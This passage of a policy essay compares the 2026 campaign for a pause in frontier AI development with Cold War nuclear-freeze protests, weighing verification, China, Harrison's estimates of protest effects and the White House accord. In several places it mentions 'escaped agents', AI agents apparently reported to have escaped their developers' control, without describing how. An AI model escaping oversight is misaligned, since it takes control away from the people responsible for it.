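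Local opposition helped stop the original plans for the Sentinel missile defence and the MX, but in both cases the government then looked for another site. National governments can also overrule local people. Campaigners in east London accuse the housing minister, Angela Rayner, of overruling them to approve a data centre in Brick Lane. Blocking data centres could make AI more expensive and slower to develop, but it wouldn't stop a company from using the computers it already has.

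The lawsuit is another way to get a refusal without Congress. A judge who accepted it could do more with one order than any march has. But the judge would be using a consumer protection law to halt a large part of an industry, and higher courts would have plenty of chances to reverse the order.

### Allies, China and checking the limits

West European governments had influence over the Euromissiles because Washington needed their consent to deploy them, whereas American companies don't need Britain's permission to train a model in Texas. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than 70 British parliamentarians have pressed Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support international safeguards, and *One year of PauseAI UK* mentions an open letter signed by 63 politicians. If Burnham agreed with them, he could raise the matter with Trump, but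 he would have much less leverage than Helmut Schmidt had over the missiles.

The European Union has more power over AI companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission was also planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents, according to the Reuters account. Restricting market access could matter because companies want European customers, but a company could keep a model off the European market and still develop it.

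Opponents of an AI pause usually cite China, as opponents of a nuclear freeze cited the Soviet Union. China has made no offer on AI comparable to Moscow's halts to nuclear testing. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed "joint guardrails", without giving details. The Chinese account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that AI should always remain under human control, a general statement of the kind found in many Cold War communiqués.

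A pause would also require the country that is behind to stay behind. SALT I became possible when the two arsenals were nearly equal, and each government could agree to a cap without conceding defeat. Unlike the superpowers, however, the American companies are under a common government. If Congress ordered all of them to stop, none would have to trust the others, and only the international part of the problem would resemble the Cold War.

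Verifying an AI pause would be hard. Satellite pictures can reveal a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. SALT I limited launchers partly because satellites could not count warheads, and an AI treaty might similarly limit chips or electricity. But if programmers learn to build stronger models with the same equipment, such a limit will become less effective every year.

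Inspectors could learn more from inside the building, but they might also learn how a company's best model works. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar problem for weapons. PauseAI demands independent auditors, but that demand does not yet solve the problem. American seismologists set an encouraging example in 1986, when they went to Kazakhstan and showed that a test ban could be checked, even though their government did not yet want one.

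### Harrison's estimates, three years on

In 2023 the researcher Charlie Harrison tried to estimate how much protest had helped to restrain other technologies. Each of his figures is the chance of an outcome with protest minus the chance without it. For example, an effect of 10 percentage points could mean that a treaty had a 60 percent chance with protest and would have had a 50 percent chance without it.

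| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approvals of GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| American and other national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
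| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's change | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build them | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are rough guesses. Harrison spent only a few hours on most of the cases, though he spent 70 to 80 on GM crops and consulted six historians of the subject. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. After a reader pointed out that his original method exaggerated the effect of protest by treating an outcome as certain once protest had happened, he changed the definition.

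The pattern in Harrison's estimates is more useful than any single number. The estimates are mostly higher where one government or university could decide alone, and lower where several governments had to agree. This is discouraging for a global pause, though somewhat less so for a national law. His range for Reagan is hard to check because "a move towards a freeze" could mean speeches, talks or a change in the American position, and the evidence for these differs greatly.

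Harrison was pessimistic about a pause in the short run, mainly because the campaigners lacked elite allies. He thought that few policymakers saw AI as a threat to human existence, and he was unsure whether any supported a pause. This judgement is now out of date, as Sanders and Casar have written a pause into a bill. Senator Chris Murphy has accused AI companies of a "blind race", and even Amodei wants to slow down.

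But Harrison's doubt still applies to the people who make the decisions. The president opposes a slowdown, and the known supporters of a pause in Congress are mostly on the left, although their bill is popular with Republican voters. The nuclear freeze had a Republican sponsor, Mark Hatfield, from the start, yet its supporters still needed a long fight over the MX missile before Reagan changed his negotiating position.

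Harrison also thought that AI companies were spending less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s, and warned that this could change quickly. His comparison used company valuations from 2023, when OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, so it is too old to rely on now.

### Reasons to reject the comparison

One reader of Harrison's work, who also feared that AI could kill everyone, thought AI was more like the railways than GM crops. Politicians believe their country will fall behind without it, the reader argued, so they will not give it up to placate protesters. The reader thought campaigners should get politicians to listen to scientists, and that loud protests might lead politicians to restrict useful AI while missing the dangerous kind. Harrison replied that some Swedish politicians and Reagan's advisers had also thought nuclear weapons vital to national security. That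 is true, but Sweden was deciding whether to build a small arsenal that its leaders doubted was worth the money.

AI is also useful to ordinary people in a way that nuclear missiles were not. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI even as they worried about jobs. A freeze on warheads would have saved money and deprived the public of very little, whereas a long pause in AI might delay a treatment for a disease. Opponents of a pause can fairly ask campaigners to account for such delays.

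The danger is also less certain. People in 1982 knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is one expert's judgement about something that has never happened, and other experts would give a much lower number. This uncertainty makes agreement harder to reach, but it does not make a pause unreasonable, since people buy insurance against unlikely disasters.

A harsher post on a conservative blog, Eastman's (2026) *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, treats the September protests in San Francisco, near Seattle and in Poland as staged. Professional organisers do play a large part in the American campaign, as they did in the nuclear freeze. But the rallies cannot have created an opinion that two-thirds of Americans already held a year earlier.

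Trump objects that a pause would give China an advantage. Reagan made much the same objection about the Soviet Union in March 1982. It is a good argument against an unconditional American pause, but a weaker one against PauseAI's version, which would start only when everyone else stopped too. Campaigners for that version have to explain how anyone could verify that the others had stopped.

### Did campaigners cause the official steps of 2026?

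Governments have recently done several things that the campaigners might claim credit for. On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (2026). By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, in addition to the pause bill. The talks in Shenzhen took place between those two dates.

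The dates rule out some claims of influence. The national walkout was on 20 October, three weeks after the accord, so it could have influenced the accord only if officials were worried about it in advance. The Sanders–Casar bill came out on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation and the protests that followed. The Downing Street protest on 15 September came before the accord, but a small crowd in London is unlikely to have influenced Trump.

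There are also strong explanations for the accord other than the protests. In the weeks before it, the public learned about the escaped agents, a researcher resigned, and the heads of two leading companies warned of danger. Any of these could have led the White House to act without the protests. Companies may also have welcomed voluntary rules to avoid compulsory ones.

The three proposals in Congress are a little more promising for the campaigners. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

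| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of them is law, and none would impose the freeze that Irreplaceable wants. But the SAFE AI Act includes a power to slow development, which is close to what Amodei and the campaigners have asked for. Somebody seems to have set the agenda, but it is too early to tell whether it was the marchers, the researchers inside the companies or the agents themselves.

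Private papers could settle some of this. The most useful would be a memo, written before the accord by an official who dislikes regulation, that recommended the accord because of the campaign for a pause. Red Cavaney's April 1982 warnings about the freeze are a model for such a document. A memo that mentioned only polls would show the influence of public opinion, and one that mentioned only Coxon would support Meyer's point about experts, but neither would be evidence that protest had mattered.

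Researchers can start before the archives open. Trahan's bill has been revised, so they can compare the drafts and ask her staff who requested each change. They can also compare legislators whose districts had a walkout with similar legislators whose districts did not. Organisers probably chose places where politicians were already sympathetic, so a simple comparison would overstate the walkouts' effect. Comparing districts where it rained on 20 October with districts that stayed dry might help, because rain keeps people at home without changing their representative's opinions. But if the other rallies were as small as the one in San Francisco, even a well-designed study would probably not detect an effect.

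The Shenzhen talks are the hardest to credit to protest. Xi does not face American voters, and both leaders have their own reasons to fear weapons that neither controls. Protest influence would be more plausible if officials had told Trump that voters wanted a deal with China on AI, or if he went to Shenzhen with a proposal he had earlier refused to consider.

### Will voluntary promises quiet the campaigners?

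The accord could still weaken the movement. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. People who were mildly worried about AI could reasonably conclude from this that somebody is dealing with it.

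So far the accord has not quieted protest. The walkout, the lawsuit and PauseAI's largest rally all came after the signing. Only ten weeks have passed, and the organisers had already planned some of these actions, but the result is what the Cold War would lead us to expect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty quieted protest because it ended the fallout and looked permanent. The accord lets development continue at full speed, and the companies can abandon a voluntary promise. It also offers nothing to people who are angry about jobs or water.

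Congress may be easier to satisfy than the marchers. A representative who feels pressure to act on AI can cite the auditors as a reason to wait, much as many members voted for a nonbinding freeze resolution and then for the MX missile. If the accord weakens the campaign in Congress, protest turnout will not show it.

People can also find it hard to back out of a promise, as happened with the zero option, provided the public can tell when they break it. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to judge whether the auditor's standards are good, and the companies could argue about them for years, as the two superpowers did about START.

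PauseAI's demand that chief executives promise to stop if everyone else does would be a better way to trap companies in a commitment. A company has good reason to agree, because the promise requires almost nothing of it while others refuse. Once all the American companies had promised, their only remaining excuse for continuing would be China. Some would presumably sign in the hope that Beijing never accepted, just as Margaret Thatcher endorsed the zero option in the hope that Moscow would refuse it.
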